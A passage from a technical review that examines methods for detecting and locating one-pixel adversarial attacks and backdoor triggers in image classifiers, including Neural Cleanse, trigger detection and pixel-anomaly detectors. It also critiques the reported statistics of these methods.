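$$\text{Loss}\big(t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\, |m|$$

over the clean images. The size $|m|$ is the sum of all the weights in the mask, known as its L1 norm. If every weight is 0 or 1, this is the number of replaced pixels. The factor $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts against success. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to the target label. The final size therefore approximates the smallest change that works on nearly every picture.

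The outlier test compares the sizes $s_1, \dots, s_N$ of the triggers for the $N$ labels. It takes their median, measures how far each size is from it, and divides by the typical distance, which is the median of those distances:

$$\text{anomaly index of label } k = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\, |s_j - \text{median}(s)|}$$

Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely moves them. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

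The test is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one label. A defender would normally have to alter a large part of each image to make the network classify photographs of every kind of road sign as one particular sign. If the network has learned to react to a 4-by-4 square, altering those 16 pixels is enough for all of them. The trigger for the backdoored label should therefore be far smaller than the triggers for other labels. In the experiments, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. On the road-sign network, the search recovered a trigger of size 14.71 in the same corner as the attacker's square.

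The recovered trigger does not always match the real one so well. Two face-recognition networks were backdoored with a different attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular units inside the network. For these networks, the search found triggers in other parts of the image, less than a sixth of the size of the originals. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, measured the overlap between recovered and real triggers of 3 by 3 pixels. For Neural Cleanse, the shared area divided by the combined area ranged from 0 to 0.89, depending on the attack. A defender can thus learn that a network has a backdoor without learning exactly which pixels activate it, but trigger detection succeeds only if it identifies the exact pixel.

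Neural Cleanse also examines individual images only at a later stage. Once it has recovered a trigger, it finds the internal units that react to the trigger and checks how strongly a suspect image activates them. On the four networks with planted squares, this filter missed fewer than 1.63% of the images containing the trigger while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. The filter identifies images to reject without searching them for the modified pixels.

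### Does the idea carry over to one-pixel attacks?

A backdoor is in the network's weights, so the defender can look for it without seeing an attacked image. A one-pixel attack does not change the weights. Its only trace is in the attacked image, but the optimisation in equation 3 runs over clean images.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also draw this distinction, describing an adversarial change as specific to one image and ineffective on others. That is a little too strong, because *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found faint patterns that fool ordinary networks on more than 90% of natural images. But those patterns are spread across the picture, and they count as successful if the label changes at all, whereas equation 3 requires a single modification that gives all images the same label.

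There is good evidence that no fixed change to a single pixel makes the classifier assign nearly every image to the target class. Wang, Cai and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack on 60,000 images with "airplane" as the target label, and it made the classifier label only 8,655 of them as airplanes. The attack searched for a new pixel and colour for each image, so it should have succeeded far more often if one fixed change worked on nearly all of them.

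A weaker version of the premise requires the change to work only on all images with the same original label. Neural Cleanse can handle such backdoors by running a separate search for each pair of original and target labels, and this worked in a test on handwritten digits. Even the weaker version seems doubtful for one-pixel attacks, because Su and colleagues could rarely get an image classified as one particular wrong label.

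Neural Cleanse can find a trigger for each label even on a clean network if it may change enough of the image. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse produced highly successful triggers for clean and backdoored labels alike. The reported mask size was 9,875 on a clean model, compared with 575 to 4,896 for the targets of four backdoored models. *Universal Soldier* (2023) reports that, with no limit on the mask, the search on a network for handwritten digits tended to find features of the planted trigger for the backdoored class. For the clean classes, it tended to find distinctive features of the class, which would hardly fit in a single pixel.

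Neural Cleanse's loss function suits small triggers. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse missed a backdoor that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, with anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12. The paper attributes this to the penalty on the mask, which favours sparse, localised triggers. A one-pixel change is as sparse as possible, so the penalty would not hinder the search for one, but a clean network probably has no one-pixel trigger that works on every image.

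Trigger detection also leaves out the adjustable factor $\lambda$, and Wang, Cai and colleagues give no minimum success rate for a trigger. These omissions matter when no pixel change works well. Suppose replacing a pixel completely lowers the loss by 0.4. Setting $m$ to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, so leaving the pixel alone gives a lower total. If the same holds for every partial change, the optimiser ends at $m = 0$, and the failed search gives the label the smallest possible trigger. An outlier test that looks for small triggers could then flag a label that no pixel change can produce. Neural Cleanse prevents this by requiring a 99% success rate.

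The comparison between labels is also less useful here, because a defender with a successfully attacked image already knows the target label and only needs to find the change. Someone checking a network for backdoors doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so they have to test every label.

### Two readings of the algorithm

The equations don't show how the method searches for a location. Neural Cleanse has a weight $m_{i,j}$ for each pixel, but equation 2 has a single $m$ without coordinates. Taken literally, equation 2 blends every pixel with $\Delta$ by the same amount. Changing only one pixel would require a weight above zero at that pixel and zero everywhere else.

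A defender could fill this gap in two ways. They could restore the mask from Neural Cleanse and choose the pixel with the largest weight. The penalty would favour a small mask but wouldn't force it onto one pixel, since ten weights of 0.1 incur the same penalty as a single weight of 1. Or they could try each pixel in turn, optimising its colour and weight. Wang, Cai and colleagues don't say which they did. When they introduce their second method, which needs no gradients, they note that changing only one pixel is a non-differentiable problem. Gradients can improve the colour at a given position, but they can't move the position smoothly from one pixel to the next.

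A second gap concerns what the method scores, and here the equations and the charts in the paper point in different directions.

According to the equations, trigger detection examines the network by running ten searches over clean images, which find one trigger for each label. The calculation doesn't use the suspect image, so the method would return the same pixel for every image that the classifier now labels "airplane". It could be right only if the attacker happened to choose that pixel.

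The experiment used "airplane" as the target for all 8,000 attacked images. If the method gave the same answer for every image, its reported success rate of 9.1% would mean that 728 of the attacks changed the same pixel, about 93 times as many as an even spread would put there. This is possible, because attacks do cluster in some parts of an image, but such a high concentration would be surprising. The method would then have found a pixel that the attacker's search algorithm often picks on this network, without using any information from the individual images.

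The charts suggest a different calculation, one that gives each pixel of the suspect image its own score. One chart shows an L1 norm for each of the 1,024 pixels of a single attacked image, which a search for one trigger per label would not produce. The 751st pixel, which the attacker changed, stands out. Another chart shows the modified pixel's norm for each of the ten labels, and "airplane" has the lowest value.

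The scales of the charts run to 350 and 250, but a single blending weight can't be larger than 1. Values this large would fit a colour difference summed over the three channels, which can reach 765. Wang, Cai and colleagues give two definitions of a trigger's size, the pixel's modified red, green and blue value and the L1 norm of $m$.

The choice between these definitions can change which pixel has the smallest trigger. In the earlier four-pixel example, the margin is $4x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 - 2x_4 - 3.2$, which equals -1.4 for the original image (0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5), so an attacker has to add 1.4. Suppose the trigger colour is white. Pixel 1 has to rise by 0.35, which takes a weight of 0.70 because it starts halfway to white. Pixel 2 has to rise by 0.47, but this takes a weight of only 0.52 because it starts much darker. Pixel 1 therefore has a smaller trigger than pixel 2 when measured by the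 change in colour, but a larger one when measured by the weight.

Equation 3 doesn't apply directly to a suspect image. The classifier already gives the image the target label, so no pixel needs to change, and the smallest successful trigger would have a size of zero at all 1,024 positions. The scores in the chart must therefore measure something else, and there are at least two plausible candidates.

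The method might look for the smallest colour change that stops the classifier from predicting the target label. Or it might find the colour that most favours the target label at each pixel, and measure how far the pixel's current colour is from it. The second idea fits better with how the paper describes the norm, as a distance between a pixel and a label. It would also explain the low value for "airplane", since the attacker had already changed the pixel to a colour that favours that label.

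In the four-pixel example, the two candidates disagree about the attacked image (0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5), whose margin is +1.3:

| Pixel | Smallest change that removes the target label | Distance from the best colour for the target label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 (attacked) | 0.43 | 0 |
| 3 | not possible | 0.5 |
| 4 | not possible | 0.5 |

The smallest change points to pixel 1, which the attacker did not modify, while the distance correctly points to pixel 2. The distance partly reflects how the attack was made, because an attacker picks a colour for its effect on the label, and most ordinary pixels have their colours for other reasons.

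The distance also has weaknesses. It does not account for how much a pixel matters. If pixel 3 had been white in the original photograph, it would also be at distance zero, although its slope is only a third of pixel 2's. The measure also assumes that the attacker's colour is close to the best one, but differential evolution often stops at a colour that is only good enough.

The two readings also require different numbers of searches. With one trigger per label, the defender runs ten searches in total, or 10,240 if the method tries each position separately, and can reuse the results for every image. With one score per pixel, each suspect image needs 1,024 searches for the target label alone. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes a later search for backdoor triggers that drops the mask and directly minimises the changes to individual pixels. This is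 closer to what a one-pixel defender wants to measure, but it still looks for a single trigger that works on a whole set of images.

The charts make it more likely that Wang, Cai and colleagues ran the per-pixel version. But the paper has no equation for the scores in those charts, so another researcher could follow it carefully and still implement a different method.

### One-pixel backdoors

A single changed pixel works on nearly every image in one setting, when the network has a backdoor. *BadNets* (2017) describes a handwritten-digit classifier with a backdoor triggered by one pixel. The experiment covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and in each case the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the images with the trigger.

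*TrojanZoo* tested seven other backdoor attacks with one-pixel triggers, and they succeeded on 77.7% to 100% of images. It concludes that universal one-pixel changes often exist for backdoored networks but not for clean ones. If the pixel is always in the same place, the reading with one trigger per label makes sense, because a search over clean images could find the pixel that the network has learned to react to. That pixel would be the right answer for every attacked image.

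Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, built one-pixel backdoors into patch-based vision transformers and compared them with clean versions. Changing one pixel sent 98.69% of images to the target label on one backdoored network and 99.37% on a smaller one. On the clean versions, the rate was 0.10%, which is about what one would expect if the pixel had no effect, since ImageNet has a thousand labels.

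They also tried Neural Cleanse on networks with this backdoor, using tasks with fewer labels than ImageNet, and it failed to recover the trigger. Their table lists what they call a deviation for each of ten labels, but these numbers look like trigger sizes. If so, we can work out the outlier test by hand. The median is 133.3, and the denominator of the anomaly index is 35.3. The backdoored label, with a size of 80.1, gets an index of 1.5 and is not flagged. A clean label with a size of 47.7 gets an index of 2.4, so the test would flag the wrong label.

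The trigger's design probably explains the failure. During training, Deng and Zhou placed the pixel at varying positions, making it black in bright patches and white in dark ones. To attack an image, they put the pixel at the centre of whichever patch gave the strongest contrast. The network had learned to react to a pixel that contrasts with its patch, but Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed mask with fixed colours. A network can therefore be vulnerable to one-pixel changes in all images even if no single position and colour works for all of them.

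In the same work, Deng and Zhou mapped the gradient of a whole network by computing the input gradient for 1,000 images and adding the results together. The map shows where the network is sensitive regardless of what the image contains. Vision transformers were more sensitive to pixels at the centre of a patch than to those at its edges. The map could help a defender guess where attacks are likely to fall, but it is the same for every suspect image, which is also the limitation of using a single trigger per label.

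### The one-pixel signature

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, also change one pixel at a time, and they do give an explicit score for each position. But the score describes a network. They start from a plain black image $I_0$, set the pixel at $(i, j)$ to each possible value $v$ in turn, and record the highest probability that label $k$ reaches:

$$S_k(i, j) = \max_{v} \; f_k\big(I_0 \text{ with pixel } (i,j) \text{ set to } v\big)$$

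Doing this at every position gives one picture per label, and together these pictures are the network's signature. The calculation needs only the classifier's probabilities. With 256 values per pixel, a 32 by 32 image takes 262,144 runs of the classifier.

A second classifier then uses the signature to predict whether the network has a backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained this classifier on the signatures of 300 clean and 300 backdoored networks, and tested it on another 300 of each. (They used 100 of each for ImageNet.) It correctly classified 95.72% of the networks for handwritten digits and 88.69% of those for a ten-class part of ImageNet. The accuracy of Neural Cleanse was 60.53% and 54.42%, in a test where the triggers could vary in size, position and pattern. When the tested networks had a design that was not in the second classifier's training data, its accuracy on handwritten digits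 fell to about 80%.

These percentages are shares of networks, not localisation rates. A defender could adapt the formula to localisation by replacing the black image with the suspect one. Each pixel's score would then be the highest probability of the runner-up label that changing its colour could produce. A high score would mean only that changing the pixel can undo the attack, and the score could also miss the modified pixel. For colour images, Huang and colleagues change all three channels together to keep the search short. If the channels all take the same value, the search tries only shades of grey and may never test the pixel's original colour.

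## How often did trigger detection find the pixel?

Wang, Cai and colleagues report one experiment with trigger detection, which found the modified pixel in 9.1% of the attacked images. The paper's more prominent result, 30.1%, comes from a second method, candidate detection, which returns five pixels instead of one.

### The attacked images

Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, and it classified 93.4% of the test images correctly. They picked 8,000 of the 8,655 successful attacks with "airplane" as the target for the localisation tests, but did not say how they chose them.

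They say they attacked 60,000 "testing images", but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images; the other 50,000 are for training, according to *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. About 9,000 of the test images show something other than an airplane. At the reported attack success rate of 17.3%, those 9,000 would yield about 1,560 successful attacks, so most of the 8,655 successes probably came from training images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, but it's unclear whether this makes the modified pixel easier or harder to find.

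The attack also succeeded surprisingly often. Su and colleagues could steer VGG16 to one particular wrong label in about 17% of attempts on the degraded Kaggle images, but in only about 6% on the original test set. "Airplane" may be an easy target. In Su and colleagues' results on the original test set, attacks turned ships into airplanes very often, but turned airplanes into ships much less often. If many of the 8,000 images show ships, the localisation rate largely reflects how well the method works on ships, but the paper gives no breakdown by original label.

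### How far 9.1% is above chance

Trigger detection found the pixel in 9.1% of images, about 93 times the rate expected from guessing one pixel at random. With 8,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 8.5% to 9.7%.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because attacks are not spread evenly over the image. *AESOP* (2023) describes an exhaustive search for one-pixel attacks on three handwritten-digit networks, covering every pixel and every grey value in 10,000 test images. The two outermost rings of pixels make up 27% of a 28 by 28 image but contained only 3.9% of the attacks. A guesser who avoided those rings would do about 1.3 times as well as one who guessed anywhere. If attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs are similarly rare near the edges, this explains very little of the 93-fold advantage.

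If the attacker's search selects a few pixels much more often than the rest, that could explain more of the detection rate. A defender could attack many clean images, count how often the search selects each pixel, and then always name the most common one. Wang, Cai and colleagues did not try this or report where the 8,000 modified pixels were in the images.

It is also unclear how often the method names a pixel. Wang, Cai and colleagues treat a pixel as modified if its score is "obviously different from others", but they set no threshold for this. If no pixel stands out, the method might name the most extreme one anyway or name none. The success rate divides correct answers by the number of attacked images, so an image without an answer would count as a failure. For example, if the method had named a pixel in only half of the images, it would have been right in 18.2% of those. This matters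 to a defender because a method that answers only some of the time but is usually right is more useful than one that always answers and is usually wrong.

### The case of pixel 751

The paper's chart of pixel scores covers one attacked image, and the modified pixel, number 751, stands out in it. If the numbering runs row by row from the top left, this pixel is in row 24 and column 15, just inside the central 16 by 16 square.

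The chart shows that the method can work, but it failed on more than 90% of the images. The paper includes no chart of a failure, so readers can't tell whether the modified pixel usually ranks a close second or doesn't stand out from the others. If it usually ranks a close second, a defender could find it by checking a few more pixels.

A chart of the same photograph before the attack would also have helped. If pixel 751 already stood out there, its score would mostly reflect the photograph or the network rather than the attacker's change.

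Pixel 751 has its lowest score for "airplane", so Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that the method can also identify the target label. They don't report how often it does so across the 8,000 images.

### Candidate detection

Wang, Cai and colleagues designed candidate detection to return a set of $C$ suspect pixels because an attacker's search stops at any pixel that works. The method uses only the classifier's output probabilities.

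In effect, the defender attacks the image again, using the original attack's formula and its population of 400 guesses. For each of the ten labels in turn, the defender searches for single-pixel changes that raise that label's probability. Each round of the search makes 400 new guesses and keeps the 400 that change the probability most. The search for a label ends when the best $C$ guesses all raise its probability above 90%, or after 100 rounds. If no label reaches the threshold, the method reports that it found no candidates.

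Changing the attacker's pixel can always restore the original label, so the search has a good chance of finding that pixel, but the 90% threshold may cause it to be missed. Restoring the pixel's old colour only returns the original label's probability to its value before the attack. If that value was 80% or less, the old colour fails the test, and the pixel can pass only with some other colour.

The search covers ten labels, with up to 100 rounds per label and 400 new guesses per round, so it can require up to 400,000 runs of the classifier for one image. That is about 20 times as many as Su and colleagues needed on average to attack VGG16.

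The published algorithm also doesn't specify which set of pixels to return when the search succeeds for several labels. The ten labels it searches include the one the classifier already gives. If the classifier gives "airplane" a probability of 95%, changing almost any unimportant pixel leaves that probability above 90%, so the search for "airplane" can succeed immediately with meaningless candidates. The algorithm doesn't require the $C$ candidates to be different pixels either, so several could be the same pixel in slightly different colours.

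### The best of five runs

Wang, Cai and colleagues report a 30.1% success rate for candidate detection in their abstract. This is the best of five runs with fixed settings, which found the modified pixel in 20.4%, 24.3%, 30.1%, 21.9% and 26.7% of the images, a mean of 24.7%. The table of runs doesn't state the number of candidates, $C$, but it was presumably 5, since 30.1% is the paper's result for $C = 5$.

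These runs differ far more than they should. The method makes random choices for each image, but over 8,000 images good and bad luck nearly cancel out. If the images are independent of one another, the standard deviation between runs should be no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.247 \times 0.753}{8000}} \approx 0.0048$$

or about half a percentage point. The standard deviation of the five reported rates is 3.9 points, eight times as large. A spread of that size would be normal if each run had used only one or two hundred images.

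Alternatively, something besides the search may have changed from run to run. The paper gives the network's accuracy as 93.4% plus or minus 1.65%, averaged over five repetitions. A fixed network tested on a fixed set of images should have the same accuracy every time, so Wang, Cai and colleagues may have retrained the network or drawn new images for each repetition. Either way, the confidence interval for trigger detection is probably too narrow. They call trigger detection's 9.1% an average, but they give neither the number of runs nor the spread.

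With one candidate, the method's success rate was probably 5.4%. In one sentence of the paper, the rate is "5.4% smaller" than trigger detection's, which would literally mean 3.7%. But in a later sentence, it grows from 5.4% to 30.1% as $C$ increases from 1 to 5, so the first sentence is most likely missing a comma after "5.4%".

The results also fit 5.4% better than 3.7%. If a method names its most likely pixel first, five guesses should succeed at most five times as often as one. Five times 3.7% is 18.5%, which is below all five runs, while five times 5.4% is 27.0%, which is above the mean and every run except the best. This check is rough because a larger $C$ also makes the search continue for longer.

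### One guess against five

Candidate detection, which doesn't use gradients, had five chances per image to include the right pixel, compared with one for trigger detection. Its rate of 30.1%, against 9.1% for trigger detection, therefore doesn't show that it works three times as well.

| Method | Pixels named | Localisation rate | Chance level | Rate divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger detection | 1 | 9.1% | 0.098% | 93 |
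| Candidate detection | 1 | 5.4% | 0.098% | 55 |
| Candidate detection, mean of five runs | 5 | 24.7% | 0.49% | 51 |
| Candidate detection, best run | 5 | 30.1% | 0.49% | 62 |
| Candidate detection | 10 | about 30% | 0.98% | about 31 |

The last column is also an imperfect measure. A method's later guesses are normally worse than its first, so the ratio tends to fall as the list gets longer. The best comparison would give both methods the same number of guesses. If trigger detection scores every pixel, as the chart of pixel 751 suggests, it could return its five most extreme pixels as easily as one. Wang, Cai and colleagues don't report how often the modified pixel was among those five.

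The paper also compares the methods at one guess each. Trigger detection found the pixel 9.1% of the time and candidate detection 5.4%, which the paper takes as confirmation that looking for the trigger is a sound idea. The result favours gradients, but the lead is 3.7 points, about as much as candidate detection's results at five guesses varied from run to run. Candidate detection is also a weak baseline, because its single candidate is, according to the paper, more or less a random pick from the pixels that work.

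Going from five candidates to ten brought almost no improvement, which Wang, Cai and colleagues describe as a diminishing benefit from larger sets. Part of the reason could be that the extra five candidates were often pixels already on the list. The search may also concentrate on one influential part of the image and miss the attacker's pixel if it lies elsewhere.

A defender who repaints all five candidate pixels alters four that the attacker never touched, or five if the modified pixel isn't among them. This may do little visible harm to a small photograph, but the defender still doesn't know which pixel was modified.

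### Missing comparisons

A plain saliency map would have been the most useful baseline. It takes one backward pass per image, so running it on all 8,000 images would have taken very little computation compared with the other tests. If the pixel with the largest gradient had been the modified one in, say, 8% of the images, the optimisation in trigger detection would be adding hardly anything. If the map had found 1%, the optimisation would account for most of the successful detections. Wang, Cai and colleagues also didn't test simply picking the pixel that differs most from its neighbours, which needs no classifier. Without such baselines, we can't confidently attribute the 9.1% to the gradients.

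Every image had been attacked, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate, which Wang, Cai and colleagues leave to future work. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the method. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have been attacked and the method flags a pixel in every image. It would be right about nine times and wrong about 9,991 times.

Counting only exact hits may understate how well the method works, because neighbouring pixels often share the vulnerability, as Vargas and Su found. In the exhaustive search in *AESOP*, more than 90% of the attacks were at pixels with a vulnerable neighbour in the same row or column. The paper suggests that this happens because convolutional layers process neighbouring pixels together. A localisation method might therefore often miss by one pixel. That would still be useful, since smoothing a 3 by 3 square around the named pixel would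 also cover the attacker's pixel. A rate that included near misses would need to be compared with the chance level for such a square, which is nine times higher, at 0.88%.

Testing on VGG16 may have helped the method. Of the three networks that Su and colleagues attacked, VGG16 was the least vulnerable to random one-pixel changes, so it probably has fewer pixels that could be mistaken for the attacker's. Finding the pixel could well be harder on the other two networks, and it would probably be harder in larger images because they have more pixels to choose from.

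### No replication so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a study that applies trigger detection to other networks or images. Wang, Cai and colleagues offer their data on request, but their paper doesn't link to any code. Missing code is common in the field. Morshed and colleagues rated 28 of the 32 studies in their review as reproducible, but found complete code for only two. *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, which tested defences on VGG16 and CIFAR-10 two years after the trigger detection paper, discusses five earlier defences in its survey of related work, but not trigger detection.

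Morshed and colleagues cover the 2021 paper in their review but misreport its results. The 30.1% in their table of key findings is the share of attacked images in which the defender's five candidates included the modified pixel, but they list it as an attack success rate. The figure comes from the black-box method, which needs no access to the model's internals, yet they associate it with white-box assumptions and write that detection fails without such access. The table omits the 9.1% for trigger detection, which is the white-box method. Another table in the review lists the study under MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, instead of CIFAR-10.

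## What access does the defender need, and what can be done with less?

Wang, Cai and colleagues describe trigger detection as a white-box method, and any other gradient-based method needs the same access. The defender also has to know several things about the suspect image, some of which are hard to establish in practice.

### What gradient localisation assumes

The defender needs the exact network that gave the wrong label. A similar network, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, has different weights and weak spots, so its gradients describe a different decision. It may even give the attacked image its original label, which leaves the defender with no wrong decision to trace back to a pixel. The same thing can happen when an owner retrains a network and uses the new version to examine an old image. *An approach to detecting L0-optimized attacks on image processing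 neural networks* (Esipov, 2024) describes a detector by Guo and colleagues that relies on such differences between networks. It runs an image through several networks and treats disagreement as a sign of an attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 94% accurate at detecting JSMA, the saliency-map attack that changes a small share of the pixels.

Many systems also crop, resize or round an image before it reaches the network. To find the responsible pixel in the original file, the defender has to carry the gradient back through those steps. Rounding blocks it, because a rounded value stays constant between jumps and so has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Resizing lets the gradient through but can make the answer less precise. Suppose a system shrinks a 64 by 64 image to 32 by 32 by averaging squares of four pixels. If $y$ is the average of one square, each of its four pixels $x_i$ has the same derivative:

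$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial y}$$

Gradient magnitude can then point to the right square, but it can't tell the defender which of the four pixels the attacker changed.

The defender also needs the file as the attacker left it. JPEG compression encodes an image in blocks of at least 8 by 8 pixels, so a change to one pixel spreads to others in its block, possibly dozens. Shrinking the image by averaging, as in the example above, reduces the colour change to a quarter of its size, which may be enough to restore the original label.

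According to Morshed and colleagues, many one-pixel changes fade in camera-based systems. The attack is more plausible in a purely digital system, such as cloud-based analysis of medical images, where the defender is also more likely to have the file exactly as it arrived.

The network's predicted label is the target label only if the image was attacked. An unmodified image also has a predicted label, usually the correct one, and the same calculation would pick out a pixel that supports it. The defender therefore needs to know whether the image was attacked. Wang, Cai and colleagues assume that attackers alter every image because they want to be as efficient as possible. In most real settings, a separate detector would have to find the attacked images first, and its mistakes would carry over to the localisation step.

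The number of changed pixels also matters. Suppose an attacker changes three pixels, each adding 0.8 to the margin, which moves it from -1.4 to +1.0. A method that identifies only one pixel would miss at least two of the three. Even if it identified one correctly, restoring that pixel would leave the margin at +0.2 and the label still wrong, so the defender could wrongly conclude that the attacker hadn't changed that pixel.

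Trigger detection, as its equations describe it, also needs a set of clean images, which a gradient map of the suspect image doesn't.

### The attacker needs less than the defender

The attack that Su and colleagues designed needs only the classifier's probabilities. A defender who wants to use gradients needs much more than that.

A company that runs its own classifier has the weights, so it can compute the gradients. A hospital that pays for an outside image-analysis service can't, and would have to send the suspect image to the vendor. An attacker with an ordinary account on that service could still search for a pixel that changes a diagnosis. The attacker also has the original photograph, which the hospital lacks.

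The advantage of having the weights is speed. Computing the gradient for every pixel takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, while the attacker's search on CIFAR-10 ran the classifier more than 12,000 times on average.

### Detectors trained on attacked images

Some detectors use the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a particular image. In *Efficient Detection of Pixel-Level Adversarial Attacks*, Shah, Bougre and colleagues (2020) proposed one called ADNet for robot vision systems, aimed at attacks that change one to five pixels. ADNet is a separate network that learns to distinguish the activations of attacked images from those of clean ones, so that the robot can reject attacked images. Shah and colleagues report that it detected them effectively on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

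ADNet classifies an image as adversarial or clean but doesn't locate the modified pixel. It needs nearly as much access as computing gradients does, because a defender who can read a network's activations usually has its weights too. ADNet appeared in October 2020, four months before the trigger detection paper, so that paper's claim to be the first work on detecting one-pixel attacks is doubtful.

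The detector that Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021) proposed in *OPA2D* needs only the network's outputs. According to Esipov, the defender first runs one-pixel attacks on their own network to collect examples, then trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to classify images as clean or attacked from the network's outputs. The detector does not locate the modified pixel. Its accuracy was 100% on some network designs but only 36.67% on others. Guessing would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so the lower figure may be the share of attacked images that the detector caught. Either way, a defender would have to test the method on their own network before relying on it.

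### Replacing pixels one at a time

A defender with black-box access can still measure every pixel's influence by setting each pixel in turn to its reference colour and running the classifier. This gives the exact fall in the margin, $D_i(r)$, which gradient times difference only approximates.

Most services return probabilities instead of raw scores, but the defender can recover the margin from them. Softmax divides the exponentials of all the scores by the same sum, which cancels when one probability is divided by another:

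$$\ln \frac{f_t(x)}{f_o(x)} = z_t(x) - z_o(x)$$

The service has to return the probabilities of the predicted label and the runner-up with enough decimal places, since rounding to whole percentages would hide most small effects of replacing a pixel. As with gradients, the runner-up has to stand in for the unknown original label. If the service returns only a label, the defender can see which replacements change it but can't rank the pixels whose replacement doesn't.

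A defender without the weights could also estimate the gradient by slightly raising each colour value in the image, one at a time, and measuring how the classifier's output changes. This takes three times as many runs as replacing whole pixels, because each pixel has three colour values.

| Image size | Replacing every pixel | Estimating the gradient from outputs | Computing the gradient with the weights |
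|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 1,024 runs | 3,072 runs | 1 backward pass |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 runs | 150,528 runs | 1 backward pass |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward run, so replacing each pixel of a 32 by 32 image in turn takes about 340 times as much computation as the gradient. That is still less than a tenth of the computation the attacker used, and far less than the 400,000 runs that candidate detection may need. At 100 runs a second, the replacements would take about ten seconds for a 32 by 32 image and more than eight minutes for a 224 by 224 image.

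The defender could save time by replacing blocks of pixels first. In a 32 by 32 image, they could test 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and then the 16 pixels in the highest-scoring block, for 80 runs in all. But replacing a block also removes real detail, so a block containing an important part of the picture could outscore the one with the attacker's pixel.

The extra runs give a more accurate measurement, because replacement doesn't depend on the slope at the pixel's current colour. In the earlier four-pixel example with a capped pixel, the attacked image was (0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5) and the gradient at pixel 2 was zero. Setting pixel 2 to mid-grey lowers the margin from +0.1 to -0.2. The other three pixels are already mid-grey, so they score zero, and replacement correctly identifies pixel 2.

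Replacement still needs a good reference colour, however. For a linear margin, replacement gives the same scores as gradient times difference, so a poor reference leads to the same mistakes.

The average colour of a pixel's neighbours is probably a better reference than mid-grey, because an untouched pixel in a smooth part of a photograph barely changes when replaced with that colour. But the replacement test then partly measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, so a defender might be able to find the modified pixel without the classifier.

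### Looking for a pixel that doesn't fit

Esipov tested a detector that uses only the suspect image. It scores every pixel on how much that pixel differs from its neighbours and from the colours in the image as a whole, on the assumption that an attacker's pixel should differ from both.

The local score compares a pixel's colour $x$ with its $k$ nearest neighbours $y_1, \dots, y_k$ and adds up the differences over the colour channels $c$:

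$$n = \sum_c \left| x_c - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_{j,c} \right|$$

The global score is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a colour is from the image's average colour $\mu$, allowing for how much the colours in that image usually vary:

$$M = (x - \mu)^{T} S^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Here $S$ is the covariance matrix of the image's colours, which records how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together. In a picture of clouds in a blue sky, many pixels have colours between blue and white, so a white pixel is not far from the average colour by this measure, but a red one is.

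The anomaly score is the product of $n$ and $M$, which helps to rule out ordinary features of a photograph. The edge of a cloud differs from its surroundings, but its colour is common elsewhere in the image. A small red car has an unusual colour, but most of its pixels have red neighbours. A single red pixel in the sky scores highly because it has an unusual colour and also differs from its neighbours.

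The method flags an image as attacked if any pixel's score is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images altered by one-pixel attacks, the best threshold gave an accuracy of 94.27%. Esipov chose it by trying values from 0 to 10 on the same images used for the reported results. This probably inflates the accuracy only slightly, since he fitted a single number to thousands of images.

False alarms are a bigger concern. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that were attacked with the share of attacked images that were flagged, was also 94.27%. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the matching figures mean that the method misclassified about 5.7% of each. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 images were attacked, the method would flag about 94 attacked images and 567 clean ones, so only about one in seven flagged images would have been attacked.

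Esipov also tested how well the scores locate the changed pixel, using only images known to be attacked. The best F1 score was 98.24%, with normalised anomaly scores and a threshold of 1.00. If normalisation set the highest score in each image to 1, only the top-scoring pixel could reach that threshold. With one pixel selected and one pixel changed per image, the F1 score would equal the localisation rate, so the method would have found the changed pixel in about 98% of images. There would also be little room for tuning, because selecting the top-scoring pixel is a fixed rule.

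This rate is almost eleven times the 9.1% that Wang, Cai and colleagues reported for trigger detection, and achieving it requires no access to the network. The comparison isn't exact because the attacked images were different, but both experiments used one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, and the choice of images seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Esipov's own comparison of methods understates the difference because it compares the 9.1%, a localisation rate, with his 94.27% detection rate.

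His description of trigger detection also differs from its published equations. He says the method finds the most important pixel positions for each label, then checks whether the suspect image has an outlying value at one of them. If he is right, trigger detection itself depends partly on how unusual a pixel looks.

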